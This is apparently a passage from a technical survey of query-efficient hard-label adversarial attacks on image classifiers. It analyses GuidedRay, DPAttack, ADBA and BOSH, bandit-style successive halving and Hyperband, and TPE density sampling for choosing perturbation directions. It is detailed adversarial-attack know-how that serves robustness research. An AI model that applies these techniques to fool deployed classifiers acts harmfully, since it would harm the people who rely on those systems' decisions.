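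On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7% against models with adversarial training and also 5.7% against models trained with TRADES, a related defence. No other attack in the comparison exceeded 1.3% against either. These rates don't distinguish images where no candidate was feasible from images where refinement stalled.

### Why two hundred candidates can all fail

*GuidedRay* tested sets of 200 candidate directions on CIFAR-10, and many sets contained no feasible direction. This should almost never happen if 38% of candidates are feasible.

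Each of the 100 trials began with the sign direction of one target-class image, the seed. *GuidedRay* made variants of the image by adding noise, mixing in another target-class image or substituting another one, and kept those that the model still assigned to the target class. It grouped the variants by how many signs differed from the seed and scanned 200 directions per set:

| Set of 200 directions | Signs that differ from the seed | Average cosine between pairs | Feasible directions | Sets with at least one |
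|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 3% | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% |
| Medium diversity | 26% | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% |
| High diversity | 43% | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% |
| RayS | no seed | 0.85 | 18.6% | 72% |

If 200 independent draws each had a 38.1% chance of success, the restart formula gives a probability of 0.619²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴², that they would all fail. But the low-diversity sets failed 27 times in 100.

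The share of feasible directions must therefore have varied widely between trials, despite averaging 38.1%. If q is the share among the variants in one trial, the same formula shows that a set of 200 draws from these variants fails 13% of the time when q = 0.01 and 0.0035% of the time when q = 0.05. So q was at most a few percent in nearly all the failed trials. For the overall average to reach 38.1%, about 52% of the directions in the other 73 trials must have been feasible, which means that a typical low-diversity set contained either many feasible directions or none.

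This pattern could arise if some originals are so far from their target class that hardly any sign direction reaches it. It could also come from correlation within a set, if the seed is infeasible and its near-copies are too. If the 27 failures had come from inputs on which every direction fails, high-diversity sets would have failed about as often. They failed only 2% of the time, although their individual directions were hardly more likely to be feasible. Most of the failures on CIFAR-10 therefore came from correlation.

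By the restart formula, a set of 200 low-diversity directions was roughly as effective as 2.7 independent draws, and a set of 200 diverse ones as effective as about 7.6. The small differences among the low-diversity directions still helped, since 200 exact copies of one direction would have succeeded only about 38% of the time.

Differences between inputs matter more on the larger datasets. High-diversity sets contained a feasible direction in only 50% of trials on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet. If each direction independently had the 10.1% chance of being feasible found in the ImageNet scans, a set of 200 would contain no feasible direction less than once in a billion trials. Making the directions more diverse can't remove much of the remaining correlation between them, because they all start from the same original image. Any other image is likely to be brighter where the original is very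 dark, and darker where it is very bright. If pixel values were independent and uniform, sign directions towards two unrelated images would have an average cosine of 1/3, about the same as in the diverse CIFAR-10 sets.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of diversity. The variants that differ most from the seed are probably the ones made from other target-class images, so the diverse sets also carry more information about the class. Either way, another reference helps an attacker more than many further variations on the first. After 10,000 tests, GuidedRay had failed to find a feasible direction for 58% of ImageNet pictures with one reference and 25% with ten.

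### Directions from the frequencies of the original image

In untargeted attacks, where GuidedRay gains little or nothing over RayS, the attacker needs a starting direction along which the decision boundary is close. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* builds one from the original image alone, without querying the model. Its attack, DPAttack, separates the image into brightness and colour channels, cuts these into small square blocks, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. DPAttack measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, draws random noise with the same variances, converts it back to pixels, and keeps only the signs as the starting direction.

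The argument is that models are most sensitive to noise at the frequencies where natural images vary most, so noise with the same frequency profile should point roughly along the gradient. The evidence for that link is uneven. In the brightness channel, the correlation between a model's sensitivity and the image's variance was 0.81 for ViT-B-32, a transformer, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. In ResNet-50's colour channels the correlation was above 0.9, but in the same paper, models were much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

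A theorem in the same paper makes the claim precise. Let u hold the signs of the true gradient of the loss and d the starting direction. The average agreement between them, which is 1 if all signs match and 0 if half do, satisfies

E[(1/n) · Σ dᵢuᵢ] ≥ γ − ε.

Here γ is the expected agreement between d and a statistical stand-in for the gradient, and ε bounds the error from using the stand-in. Random noise has an expected agreement of zero, so under the theorem the new start is better whenever γ exceeds ε.

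The proof gets a positive γ by assuming that the sampled noise correlates with the stand-in gradient on average across frequencies. The sampling step doesn't justify this assumption, because DPAttack draws the noise symmetrically around zero. This makes d and −d equally likely, so the expected agreement with any fixed gradient is zero, just as for plain noise. Matching the variances determines how strong each wave pattern is, but not whether it is added or subtracted.

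Matching the noise's frequencies to the gradient's can still help, because it makes the noise's alignment with the gradient vary more between draws. Noise concentrated at frequencies where the gradient is strong tends to point clearly with or against the gradient, while plain noise is nearly perpendicular to it. An attacker can test a few draws and keep one that points the right way. DPAttack does something similar, using about 15 queries on standard models to compare directions made with different block sizes.

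The frequency-based direction starts much closer to the boundary than Gaussian noise, the direction towards another image or RayS's start. On ResNet-50, its average ℓ∞ distance was 0.078, compared with 0.363, 0.362 and 0.518 respectively. Two simpler patterns did nearly as well without using frequency statistics, with averages of 0.091 for randomly coloured squares and 0.108 for alternating runs of +1 and −1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign.

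In an ablation, the paper varied the start and the search separately, with 500 queries for each image. One search flips blocks of equal size, as RayS does. DPAttack's own search flips whole runs of equal sign in the starting direction, so that it doesn't cut through the pattern. The attack success rates on ViT and on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 were:

| Starting direction | ViT, equal blocks | ViT, whole runs | Robust model, equal blocks | Robust model, whole runs |
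|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Another image | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All ones | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Frequency-based or coloured squares, whichever is closer | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

With equal blocks, the frequency-based start did no better than the all-ones start on ViT and much worse on the robust model. It had a clear advantage only on ViT with the search designed for it. With that search, it also led by two points on the robust model, but each rate comes from 200 images, so the lead amounts to four images.

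The method also helps little with targeted attacks. The variances describe how strong each pattern is but not where its light and dark parts fall. According to the paper, this probably limits how well the method can steer an image towards a chosen class.

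## Eliminating weak directions by successive halving

Most starting directions lead to longer perturbations than the best one does, however the attacker chooses them. Random restarts still run the full base attack from each one. Successive halving tries every direction with a few queries, discards the worse half, and uses the saved queries on the directions that remain.

Successive halving comes from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, pulls one arm at a time, and sees only that arm's result. In best-arm identification, the player's goal is to name the best arm at the end, regardless of the money won along the way. In the fixed-budget version, the player has B pulls to divide among n arms.

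In a ray search, each arm is a starting direction. A pull runs a batch of base-attack steps, continuing from where the last batch in that direction stopped. The loss is the boundary distance at the end of the batch. The attacker wants the direction that will end at the shortest distance.

### Losses that converge

In the standard stochastic version of the problem, each pull of an arm gives an independent random draw around a fixed true average. Probability theory bounds how far the observed average of the draws is likely to be from the true one, so the player can rule out an arm with a known confidence when its observed average is clearly too high.

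The boundary distance after ten batches depends on the nine before it, and the average of the ten distances is of no interest. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) defines a version of the bandit problem that fits this case better. The paper applies it to tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. Each arm is one setting, and each pull trains the model a little further. The loss of arm i after t pulls approaches a limit νᵢ at an unknown rate, and the player wants the arm with the lowest limit.

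Successive halving assumes that each arm's losses approach a limit and don't depend on what the player does with the other arms. A ray search against an unchanging model meets both conditions if the attacker records the shortest distance found so far in each run. That distance has a limit because it never rises and can't fall below zero, and work on one direction doesn't affect the others.

Because the rate is unknown, the player can never rule out an arm for certain. A direction that has stayed at 1.2 for a thousand queries may still fall to 0.8.

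### The schedule

Successive halving splits the budget equally between ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds (the number of halvings that reduce n arms to one). In each round, the surviving arms get equal shares, and the half with the lower losses goes on to the next. With 32 directions and 32,000 queries, there are five rounds of 6,400 queries:

| Round | Directions | New queries for each | Total for each so far | Directions kept |
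|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 200 | 200 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 400 | 600 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 1,400 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3,200 | 6,200 | 1 |

Splitting the queries equally would give each direction 1,000. Under halving, the last two directions get 6,200 each, but half the directions get only 200. Sign-OPT makes 200 comparisons for a single step and needs further queries to measure the distance, so the first cut in this schedule would depend mainly on how close the boundary was in each direction at the start.

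### What the guarantee covers

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving finds the best arm if the budget is large enough. Number the arms so that ν₁ < ν₂ ≤ … ≤ νₙ. Let γ̄(t) be the furthest that any arm's loss can still be from its limit after t or more pulls, and let γ̄⁻¹(a) be the number of pulls needed to bring this down to a. Halving returns arm 1 whenever B > z, where

z = 2⌈log₂ n⌉ · max over i ≥ 2 of i · [1 + γ̄⁻¹((νᵢ − ν₁)/2)].

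The term (νᵢ − ν₁)/2 is half the gap between the limits of arm i and the best arm. Once both losses are closer to their limits than this, they must be in the right order. The factor i reduces the budget needed to separate arms whose limits are nearly the same as the best one's. These arms need many pulls, but halving only has to tell them apart in the late rounds, when few arms share the budget.

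For example, let one pull be a batch of 200 queries, let the 32 directions have limits of 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.31, and let γ̄(t) = 0.5/t. The two lowest limits differ by 0.01, so separating those directions takes 100 pulls of each. The maximum falls at i = 2, so z = 2 · 5 · 2 · 101 = 2,020 pulls, or 404,000 queries. With equal shares, the player may pick the wrong arm unless the budget reaches n · γ̄⁻¹((ν₂ − ν₁)/2) = 3,200 pulls, or 640,000 queries. The advantage of halving grows with the number of arms. For limits spread evenly over a fixed range, Jamieson and Talwalkar compare 4n·log₂ n for halving with n² for equal shares, or about 40,000 with a million for 1,000 arms.

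The schedule in the table has 160 pulls, less than a twelfth of z. At that budget only a weaker bound applies, under which the chosen arm's limit exceeds the best one by at most

2⌈log₂ n⌉ · γ̄(⌊B/(n⌈log₂ n⌉)⌋).

In the example this bound is 5.0, which is uninformative because all the limits lie within 0.31 of each other. The corresponding bound for equal shares is 0.2. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer halving at 32,000 queries, and the case for it depends on how boundary distances behave in practice.

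Recorded distances behave better than the theorem assumes in one respect, because they only decrease and so never drop below their limits. The best direction therefore ranks ahead of direction i as soon as its recorded distance is below νᵢ, the limit for direction i, even if direction i's own distance is still far above that limit. Halving can eliminate the best direction only if that direction's distance decreases slowly.

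### The argument for elimination

The case for discarding directions early rests on four premises:

1. Runs from different directions end at different distances.
2. The attacker can pause a run and resume it later without losing progress.
3. Trying more directions is worth more than finishing every run.
4. A direction's rank after a short run predicts its rank after a long one.

The spread of Sign-OPT's final distances on MNIST, and the much wider spread on boosted trees, suggest that runs end at different distances. Runs are also easy to pause, because the attacker only has to store the direction, its distance and, if the attack uses momentum, one more vector.

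The benefit of trying more directions depends on how rare good ones are. Suppose a full run takes 6,200 queries and 5% of random starts lead to a good perturbation. A budget of 32,000 queries allows five full runs, which have a 23% chance of including at least one good one. A pool of 32 directions has an 81% chance of containing a good one. Halving would succeed 81% of the time if it always kept a good direction when there was one, but only 10% of the time if the early ranking were random, because it would then amount to two full runs from random starts.

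To match five full runs, halving has to run a good direction to completion in 28% of the cases where the pool contains one, compared with 12% by chance. So the early ranking doesn't have to be accurate, but it does have to be clearly better than random, and elimination can fail when it isn't.

In the toy classifier with the added wall, for example, the boundary is 0.60 away straight up, and a search that starts in that direction ends on the right at a distance of 0.43. In the direction 58 degrees above straight left, the boundary is 0.66 away, but a search that starts there ends at 0.35. An attacker who ranks these two directions before running the base attack discards the better one. If each search first takes one step that turns it by 10 degrees, the distances become 0.57 and 0.52, and the attacker keeps the better direction.

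The search needs many more queries before it can judge a direction that improves slowly. For example, 31 of the 32 directions might start at 2.0 and approach 1.2, with the excess over 1.2 halving every 200 queries. The last direction might start at 2.6 and approach 0.8, with the excess over 0.8 halving every 1,000 queries.

| Queries spent on the direction | Each of the 31 | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
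| 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 200 | 1.60 | 2.37 |
| 600 | 1.30 | 1.99 |
| 1,400 | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| 3,000 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 6,200 | 1.20 | 0.82 |

Successive halving drops the slow-starting direction at the first cut, when it ranks last. That direction would have won by a wide margin, but it takes the lead only after about 2,170 queries, and running all 32 directions that far would use more than twice the whole budget. Splitting the budget equally among the directions also misses it, since it is still at 1.70 after 1,000 queries. Running five randomly chosen directions in full would include it 16% of the time.

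Such directions can't be very common on MNIST, because successive halving from 30 starting directions successfully attacked 55% of images, only two percentage points fewer than running all 30 to the end. Halving used about a fifth of the queries.

### The cutting interval

The number of queries that each direction gets before a cut is the cutting interval. Xiao and colleagues found that BOSH threw away good directions when the interval was too short and used too many queries when it was too long. They tuned it on a subset of images, and found that images from the same dataset tend to share a similar best value. The settings for Sign-OPT were:

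| Dataset | Queries before the first cut | Growth of the interval after each cut | Maximum per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,500 | × 1.4 | 40,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | × 1.3 | 20,000 |
| ImageNet | 6,000 | × 1.6 | 200,000 |

On MNIST this allows up to 17 Sign-OPT steps before the first cut, compared with at most one in the 32-direction schedule. BOSH also lengthens the interval between cuts by less than a factor of two each time. When the pool halves and the interval grows by a factor of 1.4, each round uses 30% fewer queries than the last, so a larger share of the queries goes to the early rounds, where a mistaken cut does the most harm.

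The published settings don't quite match the published query counts. Searching thirty directions with 3,500 queries each and then fifteen with 4,900 each already takes 178,500 queries per image, but the whole MNIST run with halving alone used 161,183. Some searches must have stopped early, or the experiment used a shorter interval than the one listed.

### Hedging with Hyperband

An attacker without images to tune on can try several intervals at once. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) proposed this for hyperparameters in *Hyperband*. Their algorithm runs successive halving several times. Each run, called a bracket, makes a different trade-off between the number of arms and the budget per arm before the first cut. By default, the algorithm keeps a third of the arms at each cut instead of half.

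Their example has five brackets and a maximum of 81 units of training per arm. If a unit is a batch of 200 queries, the brackets would treat the slow starter as follows:

| Directions at the start | Queries for each before the first cut | Slow starter survives the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 200 | no |
| 27 | 600 | no |
| 9 | 1,800 | no |
| 6 | 5,400 | yes |
| 5 | 16,200 (no cut) | yes |

This protection is limited because the brackets that give slow starters enough time have room for only eleven directions. If one random start in 32 is a slow starter of this kind, Hyperband finds one 29% of the time and uses about 281,000 queries. The same number of queries would allow 17 full runs, which would find one 42% of the time. Hyperband is useful to an attacker who doesn't know whether slow starters matter, but it uses more queries than the right interval would. Li and colleagues prove that the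 increase is at most a logarithmic factor.

In all but two sets of their experiments, the bracket with the earliest cuts did better than the full algorithm, and they write that in hindsight they should have run only that bracket. They also describe as an open problem how to handle settings that converge much more slowly but eventually lead to better models.

Early cuts may not be equally safe in attacks. Li and colleagues explain that cutting early works when the quality of arms becomes clear quickly or when most random arms are bad, and that arms with similar final losses take more resources to separate. Sign-OPT's end points lay close together on the MNIST network, which favours fewer directions and later cuts. They lay much further apart on boosted trees, so an early cut there is less likely to lose a good direction.

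### When losses can do anything

These guarantees all assume that losses converge. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. In its setting, an adversary fixes the reward for every arm in every round in advance, and the player looks for the arm with the highest total reward. Any method that eliminates arms early is easy to defeat, because the adversary can make the early rewards uninformative.

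The player's best defence is to pick arms uniformly at random throughout. With K arms, n rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, and a gap Δ between the average rewards of the best two arms, the probability of naming the wrong arm is at most

K · exp(−3nΔ²/(28K)).

With 32 arms and a gap of 0.1, this bound falls below 5% after about 193,000 rounds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when there are many arms, and that no method can be optimal for both adversarial and random rewards.

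An attack on an unchanging classifier is an easier problem. The distance reached along a direction depends on how many steps the base attack has taken there, not on when it took them, so nothing can time the results to mislead the attacker. But the attacker wants to know the distance a direction will reach after more steps, rather than a total over the past. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that predicting an arm's next reward is impossible if the adversary can choose it freely. Without some assumption about convergence, even equal shares can't guarantee that the attacker continues with the right direction.

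Wrongly eliminating a direction does only limited damage to a robustness test, because the upper bound the attacker reports is looser but still valid.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

Elimination requires only the order of the distances, not their exact values. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses this to save queries in its approximation decision boundary attack. Like GuidedRay's one-query screening test, the attack tries a direction at a chosen distance before measuring anything precisely, but it does so to compare two candidates.

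The attack starts from the all-ones direction, as RayS does, and flips two neighbouring blocks of signs separately to get two candidates. It tests both at the best distance so far. If the model classifies both points correctly, the attack drops both candidates, since neither is an improvement. If the model misclassifies only one, the attack keeps that candidate. If the model misclassifies both, the attack searches for a distance at which only one candidate succeeds, moving closer when both succeed and further out when both fail.

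Suppose the best known distance is 0.40 and the true boundary distances of the candidates are 0.26 and 0.33. Both succeed at 0.40 and both fail at 0.20. At 0.30 only the first succeeds, so the attack keeps it and records 0.30 as its distance. This takes six queries, while measuring both distances to within 0.001 by binary search would take about twenty. (The printed pseudocode updates the search interval in the wrong order and would never return to the upper half, but the explanation in the text describes the correct procedure.)

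The recorded distance is an upper bound on the true distance, so the attack can replace a direction with a worse one. This happens here if the old direction's recorded distance was 0.40 but its true distance was 0.24. Wang and colleagues accept this because, in their preliminary experiments, checking against the old direction doubled the number of queries and brought little improvement.

A variant, ADBA-md, sets the test distance to the median of the distribution of boundary distances, which Wang and colleagues estimate in advance. Let a be the probability that a candidate succeeds at the test distance. If the two candidates are independent, exactly one of them succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a), which is highest, at one half, when a = 0.5, as it is at the median. Separating the candidates then takes two tests on average, or four queries.

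In the experiments, ADBA-md used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per pair, which Wang and colleagues take as support for this calculation. But the average includes pairs that the attack dropped after one two-query test, so it doesn't show that separating two good candidates takes four queries. Candidates that differ in only two blocks are also unlikely to be independent.

The savings are clear all the same. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures on each of six models, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The average numbers of queries were:

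| Model | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 | 237 | 198 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 | 794 | 686 |
| Inception-v3 | 672 | 449 | 377 |
| ViT-B-32 | 1,005 | 694 | 629 |
| DenseNet-161 | 734 | 486 | 458 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 | 361 | 311 |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 98.8% of the pictures for every model, so the two new attacks improve on RayS almost entirely by using fewer queries. With only 1,000 queries, the new attacks succeeded on about 90% of pictures and RayS on about 80%. Some of the paper's figures may be unreliable. Its separate breakdown of queries per iteration gives averages up to 19% higher for the same attacks, and the RayS entry for DenseNet-161 has the same mean and median as the HopSkipJump entry for Inception-v3, which suggests a copying error.

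The attack also stops as soon as the recorded distance is within the limit. That is enough to measure the attack success rate, but someone who wants the smallest perturbation would have to keep searching and measure the final distance properly. Because the attack compares two candidates before improving either, it relies on early rankings even more than halving does. A flip that looks worse at first might have turned out better after a few more flips.

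### A different use of "bandit"

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), whose full title includes "bandits", describes a well-known score-based attack that uses bandit theory to estimate a gradient. The attacker looks for a unit vector ĝ that makes the expected inner product E[ĝᵀg*] as large as possible with few queries, where g* is the true gradient of the model's loss. The attacker keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new answer, rather than eliminating directions from a pool of candidates.

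The gradient estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. On ImageNet, a single step fooled the model on more than 60% of images when a random 20% of the gradient's signs were set correctly and the rest were set at random. Ilyas and colleagues show that NES, the best earlier method, was already close to optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. They improve on it by using prior knowledge. Gradients at successive steps are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels.

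NES failed on 22.2% of images when attacking Inception-v3 under the ℓ∞ norm with at most 10,000 queries. Carrying the gradient estimate over from step to step reduced this to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703. These gains come from reducing the number of queries needed for each local step. An attacker could run such a method as the base attack inside successive halving, using the bandit estimator to compute each step and the halving schedule to determine which runs continue.

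## Sampling new directions from a density model

Successive halving only removes directions, so its result always comes from one of the starting directions. Resampling replaces the discarded directions with new ones during the search. Model-based sampling fits a statistical model to the directions already tried and draws new ones where the model predicts short boundary distances. It therefore uses information from earlier queries that random sampling would ignore. BOSH uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) for model-based sampling.

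*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) for hyperparameter tuning. A Parzen estimator is a kernel density estimator. The tree structure handles settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the size of a network's third layer. Search directions always have the same coordinates, so an attacker needs only the density estimator.

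### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate turns a set of points into a smooth probability density by centring a small bell curve, the kernel, on each point and averaging the curves:

p(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(x − xᵢ).

Here K is a Gaussian with standard deviation b, called the bandwidth. A small bandwidth gives a separate spike at each point, and a large one blurs the points together.

Sampling from this density means picking one of the stored points at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation b to every coordinate.

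### How TPE chooses a direction

Let y be the boundary distance, since papers on TPE use the letter g for a density. To propose one new direction, the attacker:

1. sorts all past directions by y and splits them into the best 20% and the rest;
2. fits a density l to the best group and a density g to the rest;
3. draws a number of candidates from l;
4. keeps the candidate with the highest ratio l/g.

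None of these steps queries the target model. Bergstra and colleagues started with 30 random trials, then put the best 15% of trials in the top group and drew 100 candidates for each proposal. They also mixed a broad prior density into both l and g, so that some candidates came from outside the known good regions.

For the toy classifier with the added wall, suppose the attacker has measured ten directions 36 degrees apart, one of which points 10 degrees above straight left. Of the ten, the two with the shortest distances to the boundary are that one (0.36) and the one 26 degrees below straight left (0.39). With a bandwidth of 20 degrees, l/g is about 66 for straight left and 3.3 for 30 degrees above it. If the attacker has drawn these last two directions as candidates, TPE keeps straight left because its ratio is higher. The boundary there is 0.35 away, the shortest distance in any direction.

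### Expected improvement

The ratio l/g comes from a standard criterion called expected improvement. Let y* be the distance that separates the best group from the rest. The expected improvement of a direction x is the average amount by which its distance falls below y*, counting zero when it doesn't:

EI(x) = ∫ (y* − y) · p(y | x) dy, over all y below y*.

TPE doesn't model p(y | x), the distribution of distances for a given direction. It models p(x | y), the distribution of directions for a given distance, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

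p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

TPE assumes that p(x | y) equals l(x) for every distance below y*. Since l(x) doesn't depend on y, it moves outside the integral:

EI(x) = [l(x) / p(x)] · ∫ (y* − y) · p(y) dy = C · l(x) / p(x).

The constant C is the same for every direction. If γ is the share of directions in the best group, the overall density is

p(x) = γ · l(x) + (1 − γ) · g(x).

Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by l(x) gives

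EI(x) = C / [γ + (1 − γ) · g(x)/l(x)].

The expected improvement is therefore proportional to 1/(γ + (1 − γ)g/l), which rises as l/g rises. (One integral in the 2011 derivation lacks a factor of y, but this only affects the constant.) With γ = 0.2, the values are:

| l/g | g/l | 1/(γ + (1 − γ)g/l) | Chance of being in the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/6 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1/6 | 6 | 0.2 | 4% |

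The last column is γ times the score. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that direction x belongs to the best group, γ · l(x)/p(x). Ranking by expected improvement is therefore the same as ranking by this probability, and a candidate does not rank higher for having a chance of beating the threshold by a wide margin. Watanabe (2023) concludes in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* that TPE tends to search locally, near directions that have already done well.

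### The sign discrepancy in BOSH

*BOSH* keeps the candidate with the lowest l/g in its main text and pseudocode, but its appendix proves that it should keep the one with the highest. In the table, an attacker who followed the pseudocode would keep the candidate scoring 0.2 over the one scoring 3, a fifteenfold loss in expected improvement.

The error may be only in the writing. Bergstra and colleagues score their candidates by g/l, for which the lowest value is best, and so does the *kde_searcher* module in Syne Tune, an open-source tuning library. Someone who worked with g/l but wrote l/g in the paper would produce this discrepancy. There appears to be no public code for BOSH to show which version the experiments used.

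Good results for BOSH don't settle the question either, because the attacker samples every candidate from l, so even the wrong choice lies near a good direction. In the toy example, minimizing l/g selects the candidate 30 degrees above straight left. That direction is still in the better basin, though its distance to the boundary is 0.40, which is worse than 0.35.

### BOHB, the model for combining TPE with halving

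*BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) had already combined TPE with successive halving for hyperparameter tuning. It keeps Hyperband's schedule of brackets but uses a density model to choose most of the settings that enter each bracket. Unlike BOHB, BOSH adds new directions during a halving run.

BOHB changes TPE in several ways that are relevant to a search over directions. The original TPE fits a separate one-dimensional density to each setting, which ignores how settings interact, whereas BOHB fits one density over all settings together. It draws candidates from a widened copy of l, with a default widening factor of 3 in AutoML's source code for *hpbandster.optimizers.bohb*. It also chooses a constant fraction of settings at random, so the search still converges eventually, though a misleading model can slow it.

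When Falkner and colleagues tuned six settings of a neural network, BOHB matched Hyperband's final performance 100 times faster. On an artificial problem with 16 settings, it was the only method in the comparison to converge within the budget. With 64 settings, plain TPE and the random-forest method SMAC started to do better than BOHB. Falkner and colleagues explain that the noise grows with the number of settings, so short early evaluations no longer help model the full-length ones.

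BOHB also needs a minimum number of points before it uses a model. For d hyperparameters, Falkner and colleagues require at least d + 1 points for each density and begin with d + 3 random configurations. Applied to directions, the same rule would require 787 random directions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 150,531 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 200 queries per direction, roughly the number used in one Sign-OPT step, this is about 157,000 queries for MNIST and 30 million for the larger image. Falkner and colleagues chose this rule for their experiments, and an attacker can fit a density to fewer points, but it gives an idea of how far these searches are from the conditions under which BOHB succeeded.

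### Where TPE does well and badly

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes TPE as particularly well suited to high-dimensional problems, but in hyperparameter tuning "high-dimensional" means dozens of settings. Bergstra and colleagues had models with ten to perhaps fifty settings in mind, and the largest artificial functions in Watanabe's study have 30 dimensions. An MNIST picture has 26 times as many dimensions as those functions, and the ImageNet picture has about 5,000 times as many.

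Watanabe ran 1,024 configurations of TPE on 51 problems, with 200 evaluations per run. A joint density over all dimensions nearly always beat separate one-dimensional densities. The exception was a function with many local minima, on which separate densities did better in 10 and 30 dimensions. Boundary distance also has many local minima, at least on tree ensembles, so the joint density isn't clearly the better choice for an attacker. With separate densities, a draw takes each coordinate from a randomly chosen good direction, so it mixes several directions instead of varying one.

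The bandwidth also had a strong effect. The original TPE keeps it above a minimum, which helped on real tuning problems but hurt on the artificial functions. On the higher-dimensional functions, almost no configuration with this minimum reached the top 5%. Watanabe relates the difference to noise, since distinguishing nearly identical settings is of little use when repeated training runs with the same setting give different results. Boundary distance is almost free of noise because an unchanging classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker should do better with narrow kernels.

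A smaller best group made TPE explore more widely. With few good points, l has a narrow peak, and a few poor results nearby can raise g enough to cancel it. The broad prior also has more weight in l when there are fewer points. On one test function, TPE needed about 500 evaluations to find the best region when the best group was a fixed 15%, but about 100 when the group grew only with the square root of the number of evaluations. BOSH uses a fixed 20%, which is at the less exploratory end.

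Later work mentioned in the survey replaces the two densities with a classifier. TPE ranks candidates by their chance of belonging to the best group, and a classifier can predict that chance directly. This avoids estimating a density in many dimensions, though the classifier still has to learn from the same few directions.

### What the model adds in 784 dimensions

A draw from l is a stored good direction plus noise, so an attacker could get similar directions without a density model by perturbing the best ones found so far. How much TPE adds depends on the bandwidth and on how it chooses among candidates. The calculations below are based on the formulas, and no experiment has confirmed them for BOSH.

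Noise with standard deviation b in each of d coordinates has a typical length of b√d, which is 28b for MNIST and 388b for the ImageNet picture. If the stored directions have length 1, b must be below 0.036 for MNIST and 0.0026 for the ImageNet picture to keep the noise shorter than the direction.

BOHB sets the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which in its usual form multiplies the spread of the data in each coordinate by n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions. With 26 points, this factor is 0.58 in two dimensions and 0.996 in 784, so in high dimensions each kernel is about as wide as the group of good directions. If those directions are nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions usually are, the noise is about as long as the direction it perturbs, and the draw points 45 degrees away from that direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it is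 about 41% longer along the draw than along the original direction. With BOHB's widening factor of 3, the angle is 72 degrees and the distance is more than three times the original.

Such draws can still be much better than random restarts. In the hundred-dimensional version of the toy classifier, the better basin extends 60 degrees from its centre, but random starts almost never land in it. If the attacker has already stored a direction near the centre, draws 45 degrees away from that direction nearly always land inside the basin, while draws 72 degrees away nearly always miss. This advantage comes from perturbing a good direction by the right amount, so the attacker must already have found the basin.

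The density ratio then chooses among the candidates. Let u be the good direction from which a candidate comes, z its noise, and v the nearest direction in the worse group. If both densities have the same bandwidth and only the kernels at u and v matter, then

log(l/g) = [|u − v|² + 2 z · (u − v)] / (2b²) + constant.

The ratio thus favours good directions that lie far from bad ones, and noise that points away from the nearest bad one. The size of the effect on the noise is easy to work out. The best of 100 random draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations out along any fixed axis, while the noise in the other dimensions remains random. The chosen noise therefore makes the following angle with the preferred direction:

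| Dimensions | Typical angle between the noise and the preferred direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50° |
| 784 | 85° |
| 150,528 | 89.6° |

Selection clearly steers the noise in ten dimensions but barely does in 784, and in 150,528 the result is almost the same as adding noise at random. More candidates don't help much, because even a million would raise the 2.5 standard deviations to about 4.9 and reduce the angle for MNIST only to 80 degrees.

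Selection can still affect which good direction the attacker perturbs. The sign in BOSH would also matter most here, because minimising l/g favours the good directions closest to bad ones. Neither version accounts for how good each direction is within the best group, because l weights them all equally.

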